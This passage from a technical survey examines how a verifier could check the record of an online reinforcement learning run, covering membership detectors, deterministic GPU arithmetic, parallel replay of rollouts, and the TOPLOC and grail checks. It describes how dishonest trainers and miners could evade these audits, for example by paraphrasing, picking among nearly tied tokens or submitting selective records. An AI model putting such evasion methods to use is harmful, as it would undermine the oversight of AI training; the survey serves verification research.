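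This detector needs the earlier model, the scoring program and the token probabilities. A verifier with a full transcript has all three, but outsiders often don't, so other researchers have looked for traces in the outputs alone. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask the model to solve a problem and then to solve it differently. They compare how uncertain the model is at each token in the two answers. If the pattern hardly changes, they suspect that reinforcement learning has fixed the model on one line of reasoning. Averaged over four sets of problems, the AUC was 0.70 for a Qwen model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek model, both with 7 billion weights. Detectors based on token probabilities mostly scored near 0.5. Two of the four sets are competitions with 30 problems each, and half of the problems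 in each were in the training data. On a set that small, a detector that guessed at random would typically score about 0.1 above or below 0.5.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many edits would turn one into another. Answers to training prompts tend to be more alike than answers to other prompts. In one run, the answers fell into at most two groups for 45 per cent of training prompts and 22 per cent of other prompts. The detector based on this similarity averaged an AUC of 0.70 over eight models, including four public ones.

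Zhang and colleagues also tested Tao and colleagues' detector and got an average of only 0.51. The two papers' results differ even with the same base model and contamination set-up. On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Tao and colleagues report 0.66 for the Qwen model, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.53. Details of training or sampling may explain the gap, but a test this sensitive to details is a poor basis for enforcing an agreement. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look inside the network instead and report better detection than methods that use only outputs.

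### Comparing like with like

A detector can appear to work because the training problems and the comparison problems differ in some way other than whether the model trained on them. For the public models, Zhang and colleagues took the comparison problems from other collections, including recent competitions, so their detector may partly respond to difficulty. Difficulty cannot explain the whole result, because the detector also averaged 0.68 on the four models with controlled training data, compared with 0.72 on the public ones.

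Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show in *OLMo-Detect* how much the choice of comparison texts can affect detection results. They built matched sets for the open OLMo 2 models, covering several stages of training including reinforcement learning. On these sets, a classifier that saw only the words and not the model did no better than chance. The best of 18 detectors reached an average AUC of 0.68 across all stages. With deliberately mismatched sets, the AUCs of some detectors shifted by as much as 0.42. The type of data affected detection more than the stage of training did, and curated mathematics was the easiest to detect.

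A verifier could use a public random number to choose 500 prompts from the committed pool for the trainer to leave out of training. These prompts would be a well-matched comparison set, like the held-out validation set of Choi and colleagues, and any systematic difference between them and the trained prompts would have to come from training. No published experiment seems to have tried this for reinforcement learning.

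The verifier also has an easier task than detecting whether one particular prompt was in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on benchmark contamination, cites earlier work that combines weak signals from single examples into a test of a whole dataset. With 500 declared and 500 held-out prompts, a detector that guesses at random would rarely get an AUC more than 0.04 away from 0.5, so an AUC of 0.55 would be good evidence that the declared prompts as a group had affected the policy, though not that the trainer had used every one of them.

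ORL-Auditor, published in 2024, tests whether a policy was trained on a particular dataset in offline reinforcement learning. The dataset's owner trains several policies on its stored episodes, and a separate model estimates how much reward their actions would earn. If the estimates for a suspect policy fit the same pattern, the owner concludes that the policy learned from the dataset. This method requires several policies to learn from the same stored episodes, but in an online run each policy generates its own.

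### Estimating what each rollout did

Data attribution takes a record of the training data and estimates how much each item contributed to the result. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced it for online reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, an older method related to group relative policy optimisation. Its method scores each recorded step by its influence on the policy update in the same round. The scores helped identify harmful data, and filtering it out let the policy learn from fewer samples.

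*RL-IF* (2026) argues that such scores cover only one round. It examines how the outcome of several rounds would have changed if the trainer had left out a rollout. The rollout changes the weights, and the changed weights then generate different rollouts. The second effect is absent from offline training.

Attribution could help a verifier with selective records. It might show that the rollouts a filter removed would have pushed the policy in a consistent direction, or identify the updates most worth repeating. But the calculation treats the record as accurate, so if the trainer invented a rollout, attribution would estimate the influence of the invented text.

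### Trainers who try to pass the test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests any of these methods against a trainer who submits a false record of an online run. Choi and colleagues' false transcripts are all of ordinary language-model training. In the membership experiments, the researchers know which prompts they used and test whether a detector can recognise them.

A dishonest trainer could pass the test in several ways. It could train on undeclared prompts as well as the declared ones. It could do most of its training on undeclared problems and add a few updates on the declared prompts at the end. It might not even need those updates if the two sets were similar enough, since policies also improve on problems they have not trained on. It could also provide a selective record.

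Some experiments examine how to hide training data. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* reports that having another model paraphrase the responses lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.67 in one case, but this works only against an auditor who sees only text. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point during training gave little protection unless it also stopped the policy from learning.

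*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more worrying result for a verifier looking for undeclared data. Models were first trained on benchmark problems in the ordinary way and then trained with group relative policy optimisation. After this second stage, every detector tested was worse at detecting the benchmark problems, on every benchmark. The longest of these runs had only 156 steps, and the paper predicts that much longer training would bring all existing detectors close to guessing. It also concludes that the models had not forgotten the benchmark problems, so later reinforcement learning can hide the evidence of earlier training without removing the effects of that training.

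## Experiments that repeat rollouts and updates

Traces in the weights are weak evidence about an online run, so a verifier has to rely more on repeating parts of the run. It has to repeat the updates, as in Proof-of-Learning, and also check that the policy generated the rollouts and that the scoring procedure gave the recorded rewards.

Rollouts are the hardest part to repeat. Recomputed weights can differ slightly from the recorded checkpoint and still pass within a tolerance, but one different token can change the rest of a rollout, its reward and the next update. Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most probable token (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cited in *DiFR*).

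### Why the same computation gives different results

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and four copies of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00. The same happens three more times, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which it rounds to 1.02. If this sum is the score of one possible next token and another token has a score of 1.01, the order of addition determines which token the policy outputs.

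Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 0.2 and about 13.1628. If a computer adds them in 32-bit precision and rounds the result to 16 bits, it gets 23.375 or 23.391, depending on the order of addition.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, but not necessarily at random. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got identical bits every time. The order of addition changes mainly because the server processes requests in batches and splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. The lab, as quoted by the blogger Willison, names varying load as the main reason that nearly all language-model services give varying outputs. The load also varies in a reinforcement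 learning run, because some rollouts finish earlier than others. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes, including the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share a multiplication.

Reinforcement learning has an extra source of noise because developers usually generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two programs can give significantly different token probabilities for the same weights. A verifier therefore needs to know which program computed each number in the record.

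### Matching a training run on other hardware

Srivastava and colleagues' method lets an auditor reproduce a training run on a different type of GPU. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. The two GPUs may add numbers in different orders, but this usually changes only the extra digits, which the rounding removes. The method would fail when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because the two GPUs may round it in different directions. For values near the halfway point, the trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

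Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They used three types of Nvidia GPU, and every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. After compression, the rounding log took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2. The auditor needed only about 21 of the recorded decisions in each step, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones.

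Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, where the log could become very large because it grows with the number of tokens. The GPT-2 log took about 39 kilobytes per token, and each step processed only 512 tokens. At the same rate, an update on 2,048 rollouts of 5,000 tokens each would need about 400 gigabytes, and larger models would need more.

The trainer also has a little freedom, because the auditor copies the trainer's rounding decisions from the log. With 21 decisions per step, a trainer could choose among 2^21 (about 2 million) slightly different sets of weights. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since the trainer still has to use the agreed data, and they found that GPU noise changes the weights much less than a different data order does. But in an online run, each set of weights could produce somewhat different rollouts, and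 the trainer could keep the set whose rollouts it preferred. Drawing a public random number after the trainer has committed to its weights would prevent this.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that the noise is not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. Their software library, RepOps, instead makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, which leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity unused. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, and 374 per cent longer on a T4, which has less memory. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights by changing only a small set of added weights took 126 per cent longer. The tested version works only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time, so it could not repeat a large run.

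### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If training can be repeated exactly, a referee with little computing power can settle a dispute between two parties that claim to have done the same training but report different weights. This is called refereed delegation, and Arun and colleagues have a protocol for it.

1. Each party sends the referee hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree.
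2. Both parties repeat the stretch after that checkpoint and save checkpoints more often. They continue in this way until the referee knows the first training step on which they disagree.
3. Each party sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the parties agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out this one operation and sees who is wrong.

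With 20 checkpoints per round, each party repeats less than 6 per cent of the training. The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The protocol finds the right result if at least one party is honest. If both submit different false results, the referee exposes only one party and accepts the other's result. If both submit the same false result, no dispute arises. A regulator who wanted to use the protocol routinely would therefore need a second, independent party with access to the trainer's secret data and enough computing power to repeat the whole run.

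The method of Arun and colleagues seems more useful for a disputed audit. Suppose a verifier repeats one update and gets different weights, but the trainer insists that it followed the specification. A third-party referee could settle the dispute by repeating one multiplication, without trusting either side. Arun and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but in principle the referee could also repeat the choice of a token or the scoring by a fixed program. If the dispute is about what a live website showed, the referee has no operation to repeat.

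### Generating the same rollouts twice

Developers make generation repeatable with batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for one rollout in the same order regardless of what else the GPU is processing. Thinking Machines Lab published such software in 2025, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for generating text. In one test, LMSYS grouped prompts of different lengths into random batches 50 times. One type of prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal operation, but only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic generation took 34 per cent longer on average with the two faster versions of the software, compared with 61.5 per cent longer in Thinking Machines Lab's work.

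The SGLang developers also made the training program deterministic and trained Qwen3-8B twice with group relative policy optimisation. The two runs produced identical curves, which suggests that an entire online run can be made repeatable. However, this was the developers' own test, not an audit by an outsider with separate machines. At the time, the deterministic mode did not support models that split their weights into "experts" and use only a few for each token, and it could split a multiplication across at most two GPUs.

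Other work makes the program that generates rollouts agree exactly with the program that trains on them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports such agreement for a model with 1.7 billion weights, in a run that took about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one. Better engineering has probably reduced this slowdown, since PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports exact agreement in a system that generates rollouts 48 times faster than its earlier version.

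*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports the most demanding of these tests, which ran a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights for 50 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. Both programs follow the same list of every choice that can affect rounding, and they compare hashes of the list to check that their versions match. The software also gives the same results when the two programs divide the model among GPUs differently. A full training step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, an increase of 25 per cent. Jiang reports no mismatch in the operations on the list, but the software reduced the total difference between the two programs without removing it completely.

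A list like Jiang's could become part of the training specification, because it specifies exactly how to repeat the arithmetic. Steps this long also make it practical to hash the weights after every update. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and running averages of a model with 8 billion weights. At the same rate, 35 billion weights would take about 66 seconds, or 4 per cent of Jiang's step, and another processor could do the hashing while training continues.

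Developers have their own reasons to want exact agreement. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that small numerical disagreements between the two programs can make training collapse on their own. Jiang cites a run by Fireworks in which the mismatch caused the algorithm to discard about 45 per cent of tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exact agreement remained stable.

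The vLLM project reports higher rewards with exact agreement, but Jiang saw no meaningful improvement over 50 steps. Developers can also correct for the mismatch instead of removing it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes adjusting each token's influence according to how much the two programs disagree about its probability. If this works well enough for training, a developer may have little reason to accept a 25 per cent slowdown unless an agreement requires it. To repeat an update that uses this correction, a verifier would need the token probabilities from both programs.

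### Reading a rollout instead of generating it again

A verifier who has the text of a rollout can check it without generating it again. Generation takes one pass through the network for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. When the text is complete, the model can process all its tokens in one parallel pass and give the probabilities at every position. According to *DiFR*, such a pass is 3 to 5 times as fast as generation. If the trainer used a known seed, the verifier can use these probabilities to work out which token the policy should have chosen at each position.

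A parallel pass also keeps a mismatch from affecting later tokens, since the verifier always continues from the recorded token. In the *DiFR* tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched under ordinary numerical noise. If a verifier instead generated a 1,000-token text from scratch and each token had a 98 per cent chance of matching, the whole text would almost never match. Even at 99.9 per cent per token, it would match only about 37 per cent of the time.

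The method tolerates small gaps between the scores of the recorded token and the expected one. Suppose the verifier calculates scores of 8.41, 8.40 and 6.20 for three tokens, including the seeded noise, and so expects the first. If the record contains the second, rounding could explain the difference, but if it contains the third, the trainer probably used different weights, settings or random numbers. Averaging these gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

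The check is weaker if the trainer and the verifier use different hardware. With a model of 30 billion weights and two types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect that a provider had sampled at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, a change that makes unlikely tokens slightly more common. The score could reliably detect this change when the hardware and software matched. *DiFR* does not test the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model suggests tokens and the main model checks them.

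These tests concern companies that serve a different model from the one they advertise. A trainer that wants to influence its policy could instead exploit the tolerance by choosing between nearly tied tokens. If 2 per cent of positions allow a choice between two tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 20 such positions, so it has about a million acceptable versions. The trainer could search these for one with a style or an argument that it wants to reinforce. The *DiFR* experiments do not show how much a trainer could gain from this search, but requiring exact repetition would prevent it.

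*DiFR* also tests fingerprints of the values inside the network, which the provider records during generation. These fingerprints were enough to detect the compressed model after two tokens. However, a trainer could write any text, run it through the correct model and record matching fingerprints. Fingerprints therefore show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. The same limitation applies to TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method that some decentralised training runs have used.

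A parallel pass can repeat generation exactly only if reading and generating text give the same bits. This is difficult for some newer models, which use "linear attention", a faster way of taking earlier text into account, and usually compute it with different algorithms for reading and generating. Jiang found that the two algorithms' outputs for such a layer could differ by up to 0.25. Earlier work avoided the difference by using the generating algorithm for both, but this made runs 2 to 3 times slower on mathematics and about 5 times slower on tasks in a computer terminal. Jiang's software uses a new algorithm that gives the same bits for reading and generating and can process long texts in parallel.

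The table compares the computation requirements for an update that originally took 100 units, 75 to generate rollouts and 25 to change the weights. The figures leave out any slowdown from deterministic software.

| Check | Units | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the weight change from the recorded rollouts and rewards | 25 | Whether the policy wrote the rollouts |
| Read the rollouts in parallel, without a seed | 15 to 25 | Which of many plausible texts the policy wrote |
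| Read the rollouts in parallel, with a seed and a tolerance | 15 to 25 | Choices between nearly tied tokens |
| Read the rollouts in parallel, with a seed and exact arithmetic | 15 to 25 | Whether the trainer left out other rollouts |
| Generate the rollouts again, with a seed and exact arithmetic | 75 | Nothing about the text, if the verifier knows every prompt and seed |

Reading the rollouts in parallel and repeating the weight change together take 40 to 50 units instead of 100, and recomputing rewards from a fixed program adds little. An audit of 60 updates out of 1,000 therefore takes about 3 per cent of the run's computation instead of 6 per cent. Generating rollouts again is still useful if the trainer has left some out of the record, because the verifier can produce the missing ones from their prompts and seeds.

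### Rollouts from several policies

vLLM and Jiang ran their experiments synchronously, so all the rollouts for an update came from the current weights. vLLM notes that this is uncommon in large runs. A synchronous trainer has to wait for every rollout in a batch, as Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains, and asynchronous runs avoid the wait by generating rollouts during updates. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, a guide for users of an open-source training program, recommends starting with a queue that keeps rollouts about one update behind the policy, and lengthening it only if generation holds up training. Miles, a training system that LMSYS (2026) describes, sends new weights to the machines that generate rollouts with as little interruption as possible to unfinished ones.

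A verifier can still check a rollout that several policies generated, but it needs one parallel pass for each policy. Suppose policy 997 generated the first 3,000 tokens, policy 998 the next 2,000 and policy 999 the last 1,000. The verifier loads policy 997 and checks the first part, then loads policy 998 and checks the second part with the first as context, and so on. In the system of Yao and colleagues, the training code already stores each part with the token probabilities from the policy that generated it, because it uses them to decide where to cut an unfinished rollout. The verifier can compare these stored probabilities with the ones it computes.

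The record must also show what happened to the program's cache when the weights changed. As a language model generates text, the program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. After a weight change, it can keep the old results or recompute them with the new weights. The two options give different probabilities for the following tokens, so a verifier who picks the wrong one might reject an honest rollout.

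Asynchronous runs also require more storage. In a synchronous run with 8 billion weights, the trainer needs to keep the weights from before and after each audited update, which takes 32 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If rollouts can be up to three updates old, the trainer needs to keep the four policies that may have generated them, plus the weights after the update. That takes 80 gigabytes per audit, so 60 audits take 4.8 terabytes instead of about 2, not counting the running averages. The trainer could keep fewer versions and let the verifier reconstruct the rest by repeating earlier updates, but then the verifier would have to repeat several updates to audit one.

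Even with deterministic arithmetic, rollouts can finish in a different order from one run to the next. The verifier can use the recorded order and check that everything else follows from it, but it still has to trust the trainer's account of the timing.

### What exact repetition proves

If a verifier reproduces an update exactly, from the prompts and seeds to the new weights, the record of that update is accurate. That means the policy generated the recorded rollouts, the declared procedure produced the recorded rewards, and training on them produced the recorded weights. Reproducing the update does not show whether the procedure was acceptable, because a biased reward function or filter gives the same biased result every time. To judge that, the verifier still has to inspect the code and the prompts, or test the finished model.

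Repetition also cannot detect training that is missing from the record. A trainer could start a second run from the same weights on chips that the verifier does not know about. If the trainer released the resulting model, the verifier would need access to its weights to notice that their hash does not match the one at the end of the record. The verifier would not detect a model that the trainer kept secret. The trainer could also use the secret run to find innocent-looking prompts and rewards that produce the behaviour it wants, and then use them in the declared run.

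## Decentralised training runs that check their rollouts

Some developers already check rollouts during real online runs, because strangers generate the rollouts on their own computers. The trainer sends these workers the current weights and uses the rollouts they return to update the policy. Workers who earn a reward for each rollout have a reason to cheat, for instance by running a smaller model. The checks therefore protect an honest trainer from dishonest workers. A regulator has to check a trainer that may itself be dishonest, so a check that works well in these runs may be of little use to the regulator.

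### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way. The experiments took two weeks and started from QwQ-32B, an open model already trained with reinforcement learning. The tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. At each step, workers generated 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and the trainer made eight updates from the resulting 4,096 rollouts. Sending new weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average, so the workers' weights were about two steps old.

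Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates. Prime Intellect could therefore leave about four fifths of the work to outsiders and keep the updates and the checking on machines it trusted. A validator examined the submitted files, and the training program read only those it accepted. Workers whose files failed lost money and their place in the pool.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed the main check, TOPLOC, for companies that run models for customers. It uses the hidden state of the network's last layer, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token.

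1. After every 32 tokens, the worker's software picks the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state, because rounding errors affect large numbers least.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these numbers and sends the validator the coefficients.
3. The validator runs the correct model over the whole text in one parallel pass and finds the 128 largest numbers itself.
4. It puts their positions into the worker's polynomial and compares the results with its own numbers.

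With two numbers instead of 128, the polynomial would be a straight line. If the largest numbers were 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4, the worker would send the line 2x + 1. A validator that also finds its largest numbers at positions 2 and 4 would put those positions into the formula and get 5 and 9. The worker doesn't need to send the positions, so a commitment takes only 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, the commitments total about 330 megabytes.

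Computers store a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. The validator accepts a commitment if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close enough. In tests with honest workers on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 when they used another model. In these tests, TOPLOC accepted all the honest work and rejected all the work done with an altered prompt or another model.

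However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the honest results, so the absence of false alarms is unsurprising. Their main test used 400 prompts on each of three models. Even if 1,200 fresh tests produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.25 per cent, or about ten rollouts wrongly flagged in every INTELLECT-2 step.

Another weakness of TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues warn, is that slight updates to a model's weights are much harder to detect. Consecutive policies in an online run differ by only such updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that a typical reinforcement learning update leaves about 99 per cent of the weights unchanged at the 16-bit precision used for generation. INTELLECT-2's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was ten times lower than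 theirs, so even more weights should stay the same. TOPLOC can probably detect that a worker used a different model, but perhaps not that it used the policy from one step earlier.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that producing the commitments slows generation by about 1 per cent. They claim that a validator can check rollouts up to 100 times faster than a worker generates them. This speedup is far above the factor of 3 to 5 that *DiFR* gives for a parallel pass, and is presumably a best case. In the run with shorter responses, the first file arrived about ten minutes after the workers received the weights. Checking usually took less than a minute, partly because the validators checked only a random sample.

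### Checks on tokens, prompts and rewards

Because valid commitments do not show that the model chose the tokens, INTELLECT-2 has several further checks.

A worker can save computation by ending a response early. To limit this, the validator requires each response either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end-of-text token that has a probability above 0.1. A dishonest worker can still stop every time the token has a probability of 0.2, when honest sampling would stop only one time in five. The rule can also reject honest work, because a policy that gives the token a probability of 0.05 will sometimes choose it. Rejecting these responses slightly filters the training data.

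Another way to save computation is to generate the text with a small model and then run the large one over it to get valid commitments. To detect this, the validator checks the probabilities that the large model gives to the submitted tokens. If the large model generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a small model adds a second cluster near 0, because it contains some tokens that the large model would hardly ever have chosen.

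To keep workers from picking easy problems, the software draws the prompts with a seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

A worker with address 7 that has made three submissions at step 100 gets the seed 703, and the validator can repeat the draw. A worker that can register many addresses could still choose one with a convenient seed. The formula also fixes only the prompts, not the random numbers used to sample the tokens, so a worker could generate 160 responses to a prompt and submit the 16 it liked best, and all 16 could pass. This takes ten times as much computation, so a worker might do it to influence the policy but not to save work.

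The check on rewards is the weakest. Workers run the scoring programs on their own machines, and the validator only confirms that the reported values lie within set limits. A worker who reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer passes this check. The limits can't be very narrow, because INTELLECT-2 deducts 0.0003 points for every token by which a response misses its target length. A correctly scored response of 32,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 would lose 9 points. Recomputing the rewards on a trusted machine would catch such false reports. This would take little compute for mathematics, but unit tests would require the validator to run untrusted code safely.

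In Prime Intellect's own evaluation, the finished model scored 78.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 per cent for QwQ-32B. It was slightly worse than QwQ-32B at following instructions. These results suggest that rollouts from strangers did not spoil the training, but they do not show how many false rollouts the checks caught.

### grail

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system whose workers, called miners, did cheat. Covenant AI lists grail as its network for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Grail ran on Bittensor, which rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency. Miners generate rollouts in windows of about six minutes, validators check a sample of them, and one central trainer updates the policy.

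Grail's validators check more than INTELLECT-2's. They recompute the rewards, confirm that each miner used its assigned prompt, and compare the token probabilities the miner reported with those of the correct model. They also check the hidden state at 16 positions in the text. At each position, the miner's software takes the 32 largest numbers in the hidden state, replaces each with a whole number from −15 to 15, multiplies these by random factors between −127 and 127, and adds the results. With only three numbers, 12, −9 and 7, and the factors 50, −20 and 3, the sum would be 600 + 180 + 21 = 801. If rounding gave the validator 11 instead of 12, its sum would be 751. The validator would accept this difference of 50, which is the limit near the start of a text. The limit is somewhat higher later on.

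Templar Research calculates that a miner who guessed the sums would have one chance in 2^148 of passing all 16 checks. This assumes that all possible sums are equally likely, but sums near zero are the most common because positive and negative terms partly cancel. If the factors are independent for each position, a miner who always answered zero would pass a single check at least 1.3 per cent of the time and all 16 with a chance of about one in 2^100, which is still far too small to be useful.

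Some grail miners cheated by generating text with a smaller model and then running the correct model over it, which INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities is meant to catch. Others changed the first few tokens of a response to include a shortcut or the answer itself, so the policy no longer had to reason its way to the answer and responses became much shorter. These cases show that grail's cryptographic proof did not prevent cheating on its own, although TAO Daily's *Grail Makes AI Models Smarter Through Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* credits it with doing so.

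Templar Research responded with a test of the token probabilities. It tried several measures, including one for the double cluster that INTELLECT-2 looks for, but only the median and the 10th percentile (the value below which a tenth of the token probabilities fall) reliably separated honest from manipulated text. The validator tests the opening separately, because a few altered tokens would hardly affect either measure over a long text. Even so, a miner who changes fewer than a tenth of the opening tokens may leave the 10th percentile almost unchanged.

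The test sometimes flags honest miners, so the validator bans a miner only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. A miner who fails the hidden-state check is immediately banned for about two hours. Templar Research acknowledges that speculative decoding could still get past the validators.

The punishment can also come after false rollouts have been used in training. In the first version of grail, the trainer used rollouts from trusted miners while the validators were still checking them, so false rollouts could influence one window of training. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise learning, but a few false rollouts could train unwanted behaviour into the policy without destabilising it.

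### Larger models and a dispute over the network

The first published run trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 100 windows. By the project's own measurements, the model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 12.7 to 47.6 per cent. Miahi and Belilovsky later used grail to train models with 7 billion weights, and report gains of about 50 percentage points in both mathematics and programming over three runs each. Part of the gain in mathematics may come from learning the required answer format, which also earned rewards.

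They describe the same hidden-state check as before and claim that it prevents miners from using outdated weights. But they also found that very few weights change in each update, which gives reason to doubt that the check can tell neighbouring versions apart.

The main revision is that the trainer now sends only the weights whose 16-bit values have changed, with a checksum that lets miners confirm the result. This cut the average upload from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes. A verifier could therefore store 1,000 successive versions of the policy as one full copy plus about 108 gigabytes of changes, instead of 14 terabytes. It could use these versions to check rollouts. To repeat the training updates, it would also need the trainer's 32-bit weights and running averages of past updates, which the uploads leave out.

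In April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised network. It also alleged that he had suspended the share of newly issued currency that went to grail's operator. Steeves said he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Because grail relies on payments to keep miners honest, control over those payments matters for its checks, even though the dispute was not about false rollouts.

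### When the trainer is under suspicion

In both systems, the checks end when the rollouts reach the trainer. They cover most of the computation, but not the updates that determine the weights. INTELLECT-2's trainer could have collected 4,096 honestly generated rollouts and trained on something else, and every TOPLOC commitment would still have been valid.

A dishonest trainer also has different aims from a dishonest worker. A worker usually wants to save computation, and many of the checks test for signs of this. A trainer may be willing to use extra computation to steer its policy. It has the correct weights, so it can produce valid commitments for any text.

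| Check | With untrusted workers | With an untrusted trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state commitments | Detect a different model or a clearly altered prompt | Show only that the declared policy processed the text |
| End-of-text probability | Limits early stopping | Leaves the trainer free to choose among many plausible endings |
| Distribution of token probabilities | Detects much of the text from smaller models | Rules out implausible text, but not careful editing or selection |
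| Prompts drawn with a seed | Makes it harder to pick easy problems | Works only if the verifier supplies the seed after the trainer has committed to the prompts |
| Limits on rewards | Detect absurd values | Leave the trainer free to report false rewards within the limits |
| Recomputed rewards | Detect false rewards | Still detect them, but the verifier must also inspect the scoring program |
| Fines and bans | Discourage cheating | Need a law or treaty behind them, since the trainer will not ban itself |

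Sampling tokens with random numbers from the verifier would be a better replacement for the end-of-text and probability checks.

The validator needs the full weights of every policy it checks. Prime Intellect was already sending its weights to strangers, but a company that keeps its weights secret would have to let the verifier run the checks inside the company's data centre. The trainer would also have to keep old weights for audits, whereas INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the last five versions.

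In both projects, the trainer chooses the pool of prompts and the reward function. INTELLECT-2's seed formula would not stop a dishonest trainer from selecting convenient prompts, because the trainer could give its own machines addresses that produced them. The verifier would have to supply the seed and recompute the rewards itself.

A verifier would also have to check which rollouts the trainer used. INTELLECT-2 keeps generating rollouts until it has a full batch of problems, each with responses that earned different rewards. In the first version of grail, miners produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, and the trainer kept the ones it ranked highest. A dishonest trainer could use similar filters to choose which rollouts appear in the record.

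Liu and Sharma assume, as a regulator would have to, that the trainer is malicious, controls the training code, data and storage, and may collude with the program that produces the record. Their system checks the updates and can determine whether a particular example was in the training data. For an online run, it would still need separate checks on how the policy generated its rollouts.

Decentralised generation could still help a regulator, because the workers could keep their own records of the run. In INTELLECT-2, every worker computes a hash of the weights it receives and checks it against the hash the trainer published. If workers kept these hashes and copies of their rollouts, a regulator could compare them with the trainer's transcript. The trainer could then replace a rollout undetected only with the help of the worker that generated it.

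This protection depends on the workers being independent of the trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky note that grail's miners are anonymous, so a dishonest trainer could secretly run some of them itself. Grail's payment formula also favours large miners, because a miner's score depends on the fourth power of its share of the rollouts. This discourages miners from splitting into several accounts, since two equal accounts would together earn an eighth of the original score, but it also gives a miner with twice another's output 16 times the score. The standard software on one A100 GPU produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the largest miner produced more than 7,000. A regulator relying on such a network might therefore have only a few miners who could vouch for most of the training data.

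## Designs and cost estimates for cryptographic proofs, network records and trusted hardware

A laboratory that keeps its weights secret cannot give them to outside checkers as Prime Intellect does. It could instead use zero-knowledge proofs, let the verifier attach recording devices to its network, or install chips that report what they ran. Nobody appears to have verified an online reinforcement learning run in any of these ways. The evidence is designs, cost estimates and prototypes of some of the parts.

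### How a zero-knowledge proof works

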